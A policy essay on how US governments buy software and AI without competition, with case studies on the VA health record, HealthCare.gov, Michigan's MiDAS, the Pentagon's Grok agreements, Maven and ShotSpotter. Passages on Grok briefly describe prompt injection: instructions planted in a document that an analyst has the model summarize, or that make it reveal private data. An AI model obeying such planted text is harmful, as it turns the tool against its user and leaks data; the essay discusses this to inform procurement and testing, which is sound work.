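In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Liebman and Mahoney looked specifically at government IT. Federal agencies lose much of their unspent money when the fiscal year ends on September 30, so they have a reason to spend it before then, even on things of little value. Liebman and Mahoney found that federal contract spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

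Liebman and Mahoney (2013) tested whether the rush produced worse projects, using data on 686 major IT projects with $130 billion in planned spending. A public federal website scored each project from 0 to 10 by combining its cost, schedule and an evaluation by the agency's chief information officer. If the officer's evaluation was lower than the combined score, the website used the evaluation instead.

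Projects that began in the last week of the year did much worse. Their odds of a lower score were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. Projects that scored below 4 received 49% of the money in last-week projects, compared with 9% of the money in other projects. A few big failures account for much of this gap. When every project counts equally, the shares are 11% and 6%.

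Across all federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, the share of spending that went to noncompetitive contracts barely changed in the last week. This is evidence against the explanation that hurried officials skip competition, which CICA's negotiators complained about in 1984. The share going to competitions with only one bidder did rise, by 1.7 percentage points from about 20%, perhaps because companies had too little time to prepare offers.

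So rushing seems to have made projects worse without making many more of them sole-source. An agency in a hurry can meet the legal definition of competition and still get few of its benefits. But the competition figures cover every kind of contract, not just the 686 IT projects, so rushed IT projects may still have been awarded with less competition than others.

They also help fill a gap in the current spending totals, which count a competition with one bidder as competitive. Between 2004 and 2009, 29% of federal contract spending was noncompetitive and another 20% went to competitions with a single bid, so only about half went to contracts where the agency had more than one offer to compare.

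The drop in scores was about as large when the researchers compared projects from the same office, which suggests that it did not arise just because the least capable offices left their spending until September. However, the researchers could identify the office for only 41% of projects. The Justice Department could carry unspent IT money into the next year, and its IT spending did not surge at the end of the year. Its projects did not get worse then either, although the number of projects was small.

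The data left out projects that agencies had already finished or canceled. If agencies quickly canceled the worst of the last-week projects, the true effect of rushing is larger than the estimate.

The time saved by a direct award may not make it safer, because officials may use the extra weeks to decide even later, with money that is about to expire.

### Whether delays and overruns reveal anything about safety

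None of these economists set out to measure safety. They used delays, overruns and ratings because the government records them for many contracts. These measures still provide some information about how well a system works. Carril and colleagues cite earlier research on large IT contracts in which projects with fewer delays and overruns also tended to do better on practical measures, such as how often the system was available. An agency that lets a project run far over budget may also be supervising its testing badly.

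But for an AI system, delays and cost overruns could easily be unrelated to how well the system works. A disability-benefits tool could arrive on time, cost exactly what the agency expected, and wrongly refuse one valid claim in ten. A delay could even be a good sign if the agency held up the launch because a test had found those errors, yet the federal data would count it against the contract.

Investigators of three large IT projects examined how the systems affected the people who depended on them, which the statistics leave out. These cases can show how a particular failure came about and whether a different award method would probably have prevented it. They can't be used to estimate how often sole-source or competitive projects fail, because they are well known for having failed.

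### The VA's health record

VA Secretary David Shulkin decided in June 2017 to use the public-interest exception to buy a new electronic health record from Cerner without a competition. The Defense Department had chosen Cerner's product through a competition in 2015, and Shulkin wanted service members' records to follow them when they became veterans. The VA signed a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years in May 2018.

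CliniComp, a smaller company that already supplied software to VA hospitals, challenged Shulkin's decision. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that CliniComp lacked standing because it had not shown that it could compete for a contract of this kind. CliniComp therefore had no way to get a review through the bid protest system, and neither did G2 Ops later.

The VA hospital in Spokane, Washington, was the first to switch to the new record, in October 2020. The best-documented failure there involved the "unknown queue." If a doctor's order for a scan or appointment lacked complete routing information, the software sent it to a holding area that staff could not readily see. The software didn't warn the doctor, so the order appeared to have gone through.

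According to Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* (2022), this had happened to more than 11,000 orders by June 2021, including about 8,500 for radiology. The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reported its investigation in *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022). Clinical reviewers carried out 1,286 assessments and identified 149 cases in which the queue had harmed a patient. MeriTalk reports that they classed the harm as major in two cases, moderate in 52, and in the lowest category in the other 95.

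Fierce Healthcare's *Patient safety issues with VA Cerner EHR caused harm to veterans* describes one of the major cases. A clinician ordered follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but the order was lost in the queue and nobody scheduled the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and a plan to kill himself, and was admitted to a psychiatric hospital.

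The VA's inspector general found that the supplier had not told VA users that the queue existed and had left the VA to deal with the consequences. According to the inspector general's summary, VA safety staff rated the risk in December 2021 as "very difficult to detect" and of "major severity". The inspector general told the Senate that hundreds of orders were still in the queue at VA sites in June 2022.

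The failure came from inadequate documentation and testing. If the supplier had described the queue in its instructions, staff could have checked it every day. If the VA had entered a few hundred test orders with missing information before the launch, it could have counted how many arrived. Both steps were possible without a rival bidder, and a competition would not have produced either one unless the VA had asked for it. Losing bidders would have been unlikely to know about a hidden queue in Cerner's product.

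The Defense Department's experience also suggests that competition wouldn't have been enough, since the department had held a competition and chosen the same product. In April 2018, weeks before the VA signed its contract, the Pentagon's testing office judged the military version neither effective nor suitable at the first hospitals to use it. The VA could have used that finding and waited for the military to fix the problems.

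Other failures came from how the VA managed the project. VA OIG (2024) told the House that in 2021 VA leaders decided to introduce the system at four more medical centers even though they knew users were struggling with it. When the hospital in Columbus, Ohio, adopted it in April 2022, the system still had safety problems that the VA had already identified. For example, changes to a patient's list of medications did not routinely show up at the next appointment. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes pharmacy staff in Columbus struggling to manage medicines safely.

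The inspector general's later list of findings includes insufficient training before launch, faulty transfer of patient information, and missing measures of quality and patient safety (VA OIG, 2024). A better supplier might have transferred the records more carefully. But the VA decided how long to train its staff and when to launch, and it would have faced the same decisions after a competition.

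The sole-source award more plausibly affected the VA's choices and its costs. The VA never held a competition to compare Cerner's system with others on the work its own hospitals do, and Cerner knew it had been chosen when the two negotiated a ten-year contract. An independent estimate in 2022 put the system's cost at almost $50 billion over 28 years, including work outside the Cerner contract. Without rival bids, nobody can tell how much a competition would have saved, and the savings might have been small compared with the cost of training and hospital upgrades.

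Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022. The VA halted most new launches in April 2023, and the next month it replaced the remaining five-year term with one-year terms and larger penalties for poor performance. Oracle, the lone supplier, accepted these tougher terms only after the VA had shown it was prepared to stop. In March 2025 the VA said it would introduce the system at 13 more sites in 2026, beginning with four in Michigan.

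### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, opened on October 1, 2013, and almost immediately stopped working for most visitors. Only six people enrolled on the first day. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency responsible, had hired CGI Federal to build the main part of the site.

CMS held a limited competition. In September 2011 it placed a task order under an umbrella contract from 2007, so only companies already on that contract could bid. Those companies had qualified before anyone knew that CMS would need an insurance marketplace website, because Congress did not pass the law that created the marketplace until 2010.

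The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed the purchase in January 2015 and found that some of the problems arose while CMS was choosing its contractors. CMS had not always thoroughly reviewed bidders' past performance, and its purchasing decisions may have limited the range of companies it could choose from. With wider competition, CMS might have hired a stronger builder. But if it had still failed to check past work, it might have hired a cheaper and worse one, as happened with the small defense contracts.

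CMS had also chosen a type of contract that made the government pay for cost increases. GAO found that the money CMS had committed to CGI Federal's order grew from $56 million to more than $209 million by early 2014. Much of the increase came from CMS repeatedly changing its requirements.

The inspector general's most important criticisms were about planning and leadership. CMS had no overall purchasing strategy for a project that eventually involved 60 contracts. It never appointed one company to make the parts work together, and some people at CMS thought CGI Federal had that job when it did not. A second report, in 2016, identified the lack of clear leadership as the most serious mistake, because it slowed decisions and kept officials from seeing how badly the project was going.

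Contractors told Congress that testing of the complete HealthCare.gov system began only about two weeks before launch. More bidders in 2011 would not have given CMS more time to test in September 2013. CMS could have delayed the launch or started with fewer features, but it was working toward a fixed public deadline.

The repair makes it harder to argue that competition would have saved the project. In January 2014, CMS replaced CGI Federal with Accenture through a sole-source award, citing urgency. The website performed much better during the next enrollment season, although Accenture wasn't solely responsible, because a team of engineers from government and industry had already fixed many of the worst faults by the end of 2013. Within about six months, the contract's price rose from the $91 million CMS had planned to more than $175 million.

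### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan's MiDAS system comes closest to the AI purchases that worry people today, although it followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. The state introduced it in October 2013 to process unemployment claims and detect fraud. Michigan appears to have invited competing proposals for the main contract, which went to FAST Enterprises.

MiDAS compared workers' reports with those of employers. When the two did not match, it sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account that the worker had stopped using after finding a job. If the worker did not answer within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud. Some accusations arose because the system spread a person's earnings evenly over several months, so that someone who had earned nothing while unemployed seemed to have been working.

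The state then demanded the benefits back, along with a penalty of up to four times the amount. A worker whom the system flagged for wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000. Michigan collected some of this money by taking wages and tax refunds.

A 2017 state review examined 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement between 2013 and 2015. About 85% of them, roughly 34,000, were wrong. Of another 22,589 findings in which an employee had been involved at some stage, 44% were wrong. The comparison suggests that human review helped, though employees may have handled different kinds of cases. But human involvement was far from enough, perhaps because employees were applying the same bad rules.

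If the contract was competitive, as it seems, competition did not protect these workers. The central mistake was treating their silence as proof of fraud. Mulligan and Bamberger warned about this kind of policy choice being built into software, and a bidder that carried it out perfectly would have built an equally harmful system. The state could have found the problem by running MiDAS on old cases and having experienced investigators check a few hundred of its accusations before sending any.

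## Whether AI systems bought without competition are tested

Michigan could check MiDAS against old cases without a second supplier. But an agency that also wants to know whether a safer product exists can't find out by testing only one.

### Good enough, or the best available

Suppose the benefits agency picks 400 old claims at random and its new tool gets 24 of them wrong, or 6%. A different 400 claims would probably give a slightly different figure, so 6% is only an estimate. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence gives:

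1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.023

That is 2.3 percentage points, so the tool's true error rate is probably between about 3.7% and 8.3%.

The agency can compare this range with a limit it set beforehand. The tool passes if the limit is 10% and fails if the limit is 3%. If the limit is 5%, the test is inconclusive because the true rate could be above or below it. The agency would then need about 2,200 claims to bring the margin of error below one percentage point. It can do all of this with a single supplier.

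A tool with a low average error rate can also do badly on a small group. If 40 of the 400 claims came from people with rare conditions and the tool got six of those wrong, its error rate for them would be 15%. With so few claims, the true rate could be roughly 6% to 30%, so the agency should test the tool on more such claims before relying on it.

But none of these results would show that another company sells a tool with half the error rate. The agency can learn that only by running the other tool, preferably on the same claims. Suppose the second tool gets 12 wrong. Both tools fail on eight claims, only the first fails on another 16, and only the second on another four. If the tools were equally accurate, the 20 claims on which only one failed should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the second tool is very probably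 better.

An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year would make about 3,000 more mistakes with the first tool, even though that tool met the 10% limit. An agency that makes a sole-source award can still test against a limit, but it loses the easiest source of products to compare.

### The Pentagon's four agreements

The Defense Department had several products to compare when it bought Grok from xAI. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and AI Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to help develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

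It is unclear how much the four companies had to compete. GAO describes the deals as other transaction agreements, which need no published justification. Two months later, no contracting records had been posted, as DefenseScoop reported in *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said the xAI award "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. If that is right, the department compared some of the companies but did not put xAI through the same process. This is one former official's account, and it doesn't establish whether any company sought an agreement and didn't get one.

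Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that September. Her office listed five questions about Musk's role in the award, whether his cost-cutting team had reviewed it, what work xAI would do, how the department would use Grok, and who would be accountable if it failed. None was a request for test results. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the department answers letters from Congress "directly to the author".

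Outside experts asked about testing. They noted that the department had recently cut the office that oversees operational testing, and they doubted that the Chief Digital and AI Office still had staff working on responsible AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed new safeguards because their models seemed close to being able to help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but xAI had not mentioned any comparable protection.

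### How GSA handled Grok

GSA was considering Grok for civilian agencies at the same time. Its staff met xAI representatives on June 4, 2025, and a reseller's website carried an xAI service agreement with a file labeled as approved by GSA on June 26. The deal reportedly fell through after Grok made antisemitic posts, which xAI blamed on a code change.

By mid-August the reseller had removed the federal offering from its site, and GSA had left Grok out of the launch of its chatbot platform, USAi. GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination" (*Grok for Government appears stalled for now*). Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said his staff run a family of models through evaluations, then take the results to a safety board, which judges whether the models' behavior meets its standards.

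GSA listed Grok in September, after GSA's own safety team had tested it. Officials appear to have held it back and then accepted it with conditions. The delay shows that an agency can refuse a supplier temporarily without having run a competition, although GSA was able to wait because it already had deals with other chatbot companies.

### Warnings before the classified agreement

In February 2026 the Defense Department signed an agreement that gave Grok access to classified systems, although several officials had reportedly warned against it. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, quotes press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had concluded in a classified review that Grok had particular security problems that other models did not. The department's head of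 responsible AI reportedly resigned after circulating memos about Grok's safety that drew little or no response.

GSA officials were also concerned that Grok was overly compliant and open to manipulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, was already campaigning to keep Grok out of the federal government, but the warnings it describes came from officials.

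An overly compliant model does what it is told too readily. The Pentagon may not have minded some of this, since it was insisting at the time that AI companies let it use their models for all lawful purposes. But an overly compliant model might also obey an enemy instead of the analyst using it, if the enemy planted instructions in a document that the analyst asked Grok to summarize.

Warren wrote to Hegseth again in March, this time asking for the agreement, all communications with xAI about it, and an explanation of the safeguards against leaks and cyberattacks. She also asked whether the department had required xAI to fix the problems that officials had found. Her office considered it unclear what evidence xAI had given the department about Grok's safety, and whether anyone had evaluated it before granting access. Warren set a deadline of March 30, but the department does not appear to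 have published a reply to either of her letters.

### Absent testing or ignored results

The accounts of the NSA review and GSA's evaluations suggest that the government tested Grok, but they don't show how the Pentagon used the results. It may have ignored them, accepted the risk and restricted what Grok could do, or obtained changes from xAI before giving it access. Each possibility is consistent with public information. The Pentagon could help outsiders determine which is correct by releasing the agreement and a summary of its own tests.

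If the press accounts are accurate, the NSA also compared Grok with other models and found it worse on security. The Pentagon therefore had some of the evidence that competition is meant to provide, as well as agreements with three other suppliers, but it still approved Grok. More bidders would probably not have changed that decision unless the department had made a security standard a condition of the award. A published standard might also have given losing companies grounds to object.

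A reasonable argument for adding Grok despite its worse result was that a backup supplier makes a department less vulnerable to the loss of its main one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who leads the department's research and engineering, said in September 2026 that it had been a mistake to rely on only one model, Anthropic's Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). However, the backup also has to be safe for the work it takes over, and having several suppliers doesn't show that it is.

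The Pentagon has since used Grok widely. It said that Grok helped strike 2,000 targets in Iran (Stanciuc, 2026, *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*). That number roughly indicates how much the military used Grok, but not how often Grok was right. On August 31, 2026, the department also added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its chatbot platform for about 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

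*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both products had cleared Impact Level 5. This is a security authorization for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data. A chatbot could meet it by keeping data safe and still misread a maintenance manual or invent a regulation.

Michael compared the models publicly but informally, saying that users of the military's Maven program liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Speed matters for decisions in a war, but a useful safety comparison would give all the models the same tasks and count their mistakes, and the department has not published one. OMB's rules on testing before an award don't make up for this, because they exclude national security systems.

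### What Maven's officials changed

The department can learn from Maven, a program that uses AI to find possible targets in satellite and aerial imagery for people to assess. Its early contracts lacked AI requirements because the department wanted the technology quickly. Officials told GAO that without these requirements, they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliverables their software development method depended on.

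A requirement gives testers something to measure a system against. If a contract requires software that "identifies vehicles", a supplier can meet it with a model that finds some of them. Officials can check whether the supplier has delivered if the contract instead requires software that finds at least 90% of the vehicles in a set of images the government has kept secret, with no more than one false detection per image. Maven's staff have been adding performance requirements and measures of this general kind before awarding follow-on contracts.

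They also began to award relatively small contracts to several AI companies and test the products before committing to a larger purchase. Officials can then see whether each product meets the requirement and which one does best. If a company does badly, it loses a small contract, and the government doesn't yet depend on it.

GAO doesn't report how Maven chose the companies for these trials or what the tests found. If officials picked them without inviting bids, each contract could be a sole-source award even though Maven was comparing the companies. Trying several suppliers costs more at the start because the government pays each of them for similar work. Maven could also draw on computer scientists, software engineers and testing officials, whom many agencies lack.

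### When the contract leaves no room for a test

FEMA used an existing contract to save time on its disaster-planning tool, which used generative AI to help draft plans for local communities. That contract gave FEMA no way to require tests after the award.

Testing after the award matters for a tool like this because the quality of its plans can vary between places and versions. It might draft a sensible plan for a river town and then, after an update, leave wildfire out of a plan for a town in the hills. FEMA's staff could presumably have checked the drafts for such mistakes themselves, but they had no right to make the supplier search for errors systematically.

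The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, bought the tool through GSA's catalog, and GAO doesn't report whether the department compared offers first. The terms of the existing contract could have ruled out the test even if three companies had bid for the order. The department had retired the tool by February 2026, and GAO gives no reason.

Another FEMA tool used AI to assess storm and flood damage from aerial images. In this case, officials found that the model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions that didn't resemble its training images. They told the supplier but didn't document what they said. FEMA later chose to keep using the supplier for another 12 months, and GAO warned that staff elsewhere in the country might not learn about the problems. An agency can lose much of the benefit of testing a system if it doesn't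 record the results. The department had retired this tool as well by February 2026.

The VA considered products in GSA's catalog and elsewhere before it hired one company to develop a system to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. Officials later decided that the system didn't improve on the VA's existing tools enough to justify its extra cost, and they retired it in January 2023 without ever putting it into regular use.

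That decision required a comparison, which the VA could make with tools it already had. Agencies replacing an old system can often run the old and new systems on the same cases, even if only one company has offered to supply the new one. But the VA's officials also failed to document what they had learned, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention that could have used it.

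### ShotSpotter in Chicago

City governments face the same problems, and Chicago's experience with ShotSpotter is unusually well documented. ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire. An algorithm flags noises that resemble gunshots and locates their source using the angle and time at which the sound reached each sensor. An employee of the company listens to the recording, and if it sounds like gunfire, the company alerts the police.

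Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract that began in August 2018 and covered 12 police districts. The city used what its law calls a reference contract, in which it bases its contract on one another government has already signed. It did not hold a competition or make a sole-source award. The city's contract documents, which Walker (2022) attached to *Request for Information from Annual Appropriation Committee Hearing*, list the procurement type as "Reference".

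The other government was Louisville, Kentucky, which had chosen ShotSpotter in 2017 after publicly advertising for proposals. Chicago could therefore point to a competition, but Louisville had held it to meet its own needs. Louisville's evaluation couldn't show how well the system would work among Chicago's buildings and background noise, or how Chicago's police would use the alerts.

Chicago could have investigated this before it signed the contract. It had used ShotSpotter in parts of four police districts since 2012, so it had years of alerts to study. It had also tried gunshot detection systems in the early 2000s and later judged them too expensive and ineffective.

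The Chicago Office of Inspector General analyzed ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 through May 2021 in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021).

| ShotSpotter alerts | Number | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the company and sent to police | 50,176 | 100% |
| Police recorded an outcome | 41,830 | 83.4% |
| Police found evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
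| Police records linked the alert to an investigatory stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |

Among alerts with a recorded outcome, a slightly higher share, 10.9%, led to evidence of a gun crime. Even if police had found such evidence after every alert with no recorded outcome, which is very unlikely, the share would have been only about 26%. If the city paid for the service evenly over three years, each alert that led to evidence cost about $3,400.

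These figures don't measure how accurately ShotSpotter recognizes gunfire, because someone may have fired a gun and left before the police arrived, leaving no shell casing or witness. In the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021), Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general for public safety, said the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value." To measure accuracy, the city would have needed independent records of when and where people fired guns, for example from test shots by police. It would also have needed to count how often fireworks and other loud noises set off alerts.

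The company, now called SoundThinking, emphasizes that the inspector general wanted better data. It argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that any fair analysis should look more closely at the alerts that led police to physical evidence or a gunshot victim. This is reasonable, because one alert that gets help to a wounded person could matter more than many that find nothing. But the city would still have to weigh those cases against the harm from other alerts. The inspector general found that some officers had cited how often alerts occurred in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone there.

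The Chicago Office of Inspector General cited earlier studies of other places, which offered mixed evidence on gunshot sensors. Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac found in 2016 that residents called 911 about only 12.4% of shootings in Washington, DC, so sensors could alert police to many that nobody reported. But in St. Louis, Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn found that police responses to gunshots rose by 80% after the city installed ShotSpotter, with no significant drop in crime. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues found that ShotSpotter had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests across 68 large urban counties.

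Chicago had already extended the contract when the inspector general published these results. The police department asked for a two-year extension in November 2020, and the city granted it the next month, eight months before the contract was due to end. The report came out on August 24, 2021, five days after the original end date. If the city had waited until that summer to decide, it could have asked for the analysis first.

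When reporters asked about the extension, Mayor Lori Lightfoot said she had told the police to track whether the technology was working. She told CBS News that the city could no longer just sign contracts and "hope for the best".

### Chicago's search for a replacement

Lightfoot's successor, Brandon Johnson, stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024, and the city then invited companies to offer a replacement. Gallardo (2026) reports in *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* that nine had responded by May 2025, but the city had still not chosen one a year later. The procurement department has until February 2027 to decide.

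In the meantime, people argued over weak evidence about what had happened since the sensors were switched off. Johnson credited the end of ShotSpotter with faster police responses, citing a University of Chicago study that compared the six months before with the six months after. But the study left out responses to gunfire. Its author, Robert Vargas, told the city council that a single comparison of this kind "cannot carry that weight", though he added that the predicted disaster of slower responses and more deaths had not happened.

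Johnson announced in October 2026 that the city would test a new gunshot detection system in six police districts (WTTW News, *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). In November, voters overwhelmingly backed bringing the technology back (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). On November 18, the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026). The city has been changing its plan for the trial (CBS News, *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*).

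The nine companies give Chicago a chance to compare systems, which it passed up in 2018. The city could install two systems in the same district, fire test shots and compare what each detects. It could also leave some similar districts without sensors, which would help answer council member Rosanna Rodríguez-Sánchez's question about what the city expects the technology to do and whether anyone has proved that it does so. A trial of one system in all six districts could still show whether that system works, but the city would learn little about the other eight companies' products. The 30-day deadline makes a careful comparison harder, since recording enough shootings might take months.

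### Testing that any agency can use

A federal agency buying a general-purpose AI model can draw on GSA's testing. GSA tracks the results of its USAi tests over time, partly to judge whether a new version of a model is worth its often much higher price, officials told GAO. GSA was also testing several products for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts for the platform.

The results could be especially useful to an agency planning a sole-source award, because GSA has already tested competing models in the same way, so the agency can compare them without holding a competition. If the tests show that two other chatbots make fewer mistakes than the one the agency wants to buy, the agency has a reason to reconsider before it signs.

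But GSA's tests have limits. A benefits tool built on a language model also depends on its instructions, the agency's records and how caseworkers use its answers, so the tool can work badly even if the model is good. GSA also cannot anticipate every use another agency has in mind. Its safety team accepted Grok 4 for civilian agencies under certain guidelines, but that didn't establish that Grok was suitable for classified military work.

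The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help with testing. The center plans to work with agencies and companies on security evaluations and to develop methods that others can use. A security evaluation might test whether hidden instructions in a document can make a model reveal private data. An agency could use the findings whether it bought the model through a competition, a catalog order or a direct award, but it would still have to measure the model's errors on the agency's own tasks.

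That measurement need not take long. If the benefits agency's staff spent half an hour working out the correct answer to each of 400 old claims, this would take 200 hours, or five weeks for one person. Two people could finish in less than three weeks, far less than the average high-value defense competition. The agency would also need time to get access to the tool and study its mistakes, but even an urgent purchase could often allow for this.

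An agency without enough qualified staff could hire a testing company, much as the Army's Project Linchpin contracts for test and evaluation services. The agency should choose one that doesn't depend on the AI supplier for business, and make sure that its contract with the supplier gives the testers access to the system.

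## Whether auditors and the public can see how the system works

Even if an agency tests its AI system thoroughly, an inspector general, a reporter or someone the system has harmed may be unable to check the results. They may want to see why the agency chose the supplier, what the supplier charged, or how the system behaves. A sole-source award changes the records of the choice and the price, but it has little direct effect on the records of the system's behavior, which matter most for safety.

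| What an outsider wants to know | Open competition | Sole-source award | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agency chose the supplier | Solicitation, competing proposals and the agency's comparison of them | Usually a public justification, but no competing proposals | No CICA justification |
| What lies behind the price | Rivals' prices, but usually no certified cost data | Certified cost data on large contracts, unless an exemption applies | Whatever the two sides negotiate |
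| How the system behaves | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the agreement |

### Records of the choice

The public can read the justification for a sole-source award, a document that an open competition doesn't produce, but it need not mention safety. A competition leaves a fuller file because it contains more than one company's account. If one bidder for the disability-benefits tool admits that its product does badly on rare conditions and another doesn't mention them, an auditor reading both proposals knows to ask the second company about them.

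The public rarely sees competing proposals, however. Federal law generally exempts them from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, except for any part the agency writes into the contract. Inspectors general and GAO can usually read the whole file, so competition helps auditors more than the public. Even records the public is entitled to can take a long time to arrive. Arkin (2026), testifying for GAO in *Federal Information Transparency*, told a Senate committee that agencies have persistently missed their deadlines for answering requests and built up large backlogs.

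### Why a price audit doesn't open the model

An agency that receives only one offer can't compare its price with others, so it may need to look at the supplier's costs. Federal law can therefore require the supplier to provide certified cost or pricing data. These are the facts behind its price, such as wages, hours and subcontractors' quotes, with a signed statement that they are accurate, complete and current. If the data are wrong, the government can reduce the price and charge interest, and the supplier may face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act.

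This duty now begins at $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026, up from $2.5 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). A change to an older contract can still trigger it at $2.5 million. McCarter & English writes that the increase covers civilian agencies too, while Crowell & Moring describes it as a rule for defense contracts. Congress amended a section in the defense title of the U.S. Code, and civilian agencies have a parallel statute, so the $2.5 million threshold may still apply to them.

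Under the proposed limits, a Defense Department contracting officer could approve a $9 million sole-source contract alone. The officer wouldn't need certified cost data either, even for custom AI. The officer would still have to find the price fair and reasonable, and could ask for uncertified data to support that finding.

Many larger AI purchases are also exempt from the duty to provide certified cost data. SamSearch's *FAR 15.403—Obtaining certified cost or pricing data* lists exemptions for adequate price competition, prices set by law, and commercial products and services. A chatbot that a company also sells to the public would normally count as commercial, so an agency could spend $50 million on it without competition or certified cost data. The 2026 defense act also exempts "nontraditional" contractors, which, according to Haynes Boone's *Warfighting Procurement Authorization 2026*,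 are companies that haven't held a contract subject to the government's full cost accounting standards in the past year. A young AI company could therefore qualify even if it built something only the military would use.

Certified data would also reveal little about safety. Suppose the benefits agency awards a $12 million sole-source contract for a custom tool, and the supplier certifies that its price includes 4,000 hours of testing at $150 an hour. A price auditor checks the time sheets, finds only 3,000 hours, and recovers $150,000. The auditor has no reason to rerun the tests or count how many valid claims the tool refuses.

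Cost records can still give an inspector general a reason to ask questions, for example if the supplier charged for no testing after a major update. But the right to examine a company's books doesn't include the right to examine its model, and the supplier could have paid its engineers the correct wages and still built a tool that makes bad decisions.

### What other transaction agreements leave out

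Most standard contract terms don't apply to other transaction agreements, so officials have to draft the terms from scratch. In GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), defense officials said a standard contract makes it easier to involve the department's auditors and lets the government end the deal on its own. Some other transaction agreements let the supplier withdraw without the government's consent. One official who had signed a production agreement thought the government would have gotten a better deal under a standard contract, because the supplier would have had to reveal more about its costs.

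GAO reviewed 18 weapon programs that used these agreements for prototypes. Ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for later development and production, partly because officials wanted more insight into costs. Officials valued the agreements' speed and flexibility early on but did not see them as a permanent way to buy.

Outsiders can also struggle to find out who received the money. Arkin reported that $77.5 billion in these agreements that the Defense Department disclosed on SAM.gov for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 was missing from USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site. The law behind USAspending.gov doesn't mention such agreements, and OMB and the Treasury have interpreted it differently.

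About half of the prototype money from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, which are groups of companies and universities run by a management organization. GAO checked 2,431 records for known consortium managers and found that 395 (16%) named the manager instead of the organization doing the work, so a reader of those records wouldn't learn who had built the system. The department's 2023 annual report to Congress listed 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototype agreements, but only seven of them were standard contracts.

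An agreement need not give the government less access to the AI itself. Officials drafting one from scratch could ask for source code, complete logs and unlimited testing, and might get more than a standard contract would provide. But they have to think to ask, because no standard clause will automatically provide that access. Officials at one defense component told GAO that they had turned down some requests for production agreements because they lacked experienced staff. In March 2025, the defense secretary nonetheless made these agreements the default for programs in the department's software acquisition process.

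### How Britain bought Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post offices, shows how much harm can result when people can't see how software behaves. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, were generally responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. From 2000 to 2013, the Post Office prosecuted many of them and their staff in England and Wales, using Horizon's data as evidence that money was missing, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* to the first volume of its report. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases. More than 900 people across the United Kingdom were wrongly convicted, and at least 13 suicides are linked to the scandal, according to Stotles' *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract*.

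The government bought the original system competitively. A minister told Parliament that the three shortlisted bidders were Cardlink, IBM and Pathway (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 February 1996 vol 271 c466W*, 1996). In May 1996 the Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters chose Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. ICL Pathway called the contest "a lengthy competitive bid". The company would design, build, finance and operate the system, and collect a fee for each transaction.

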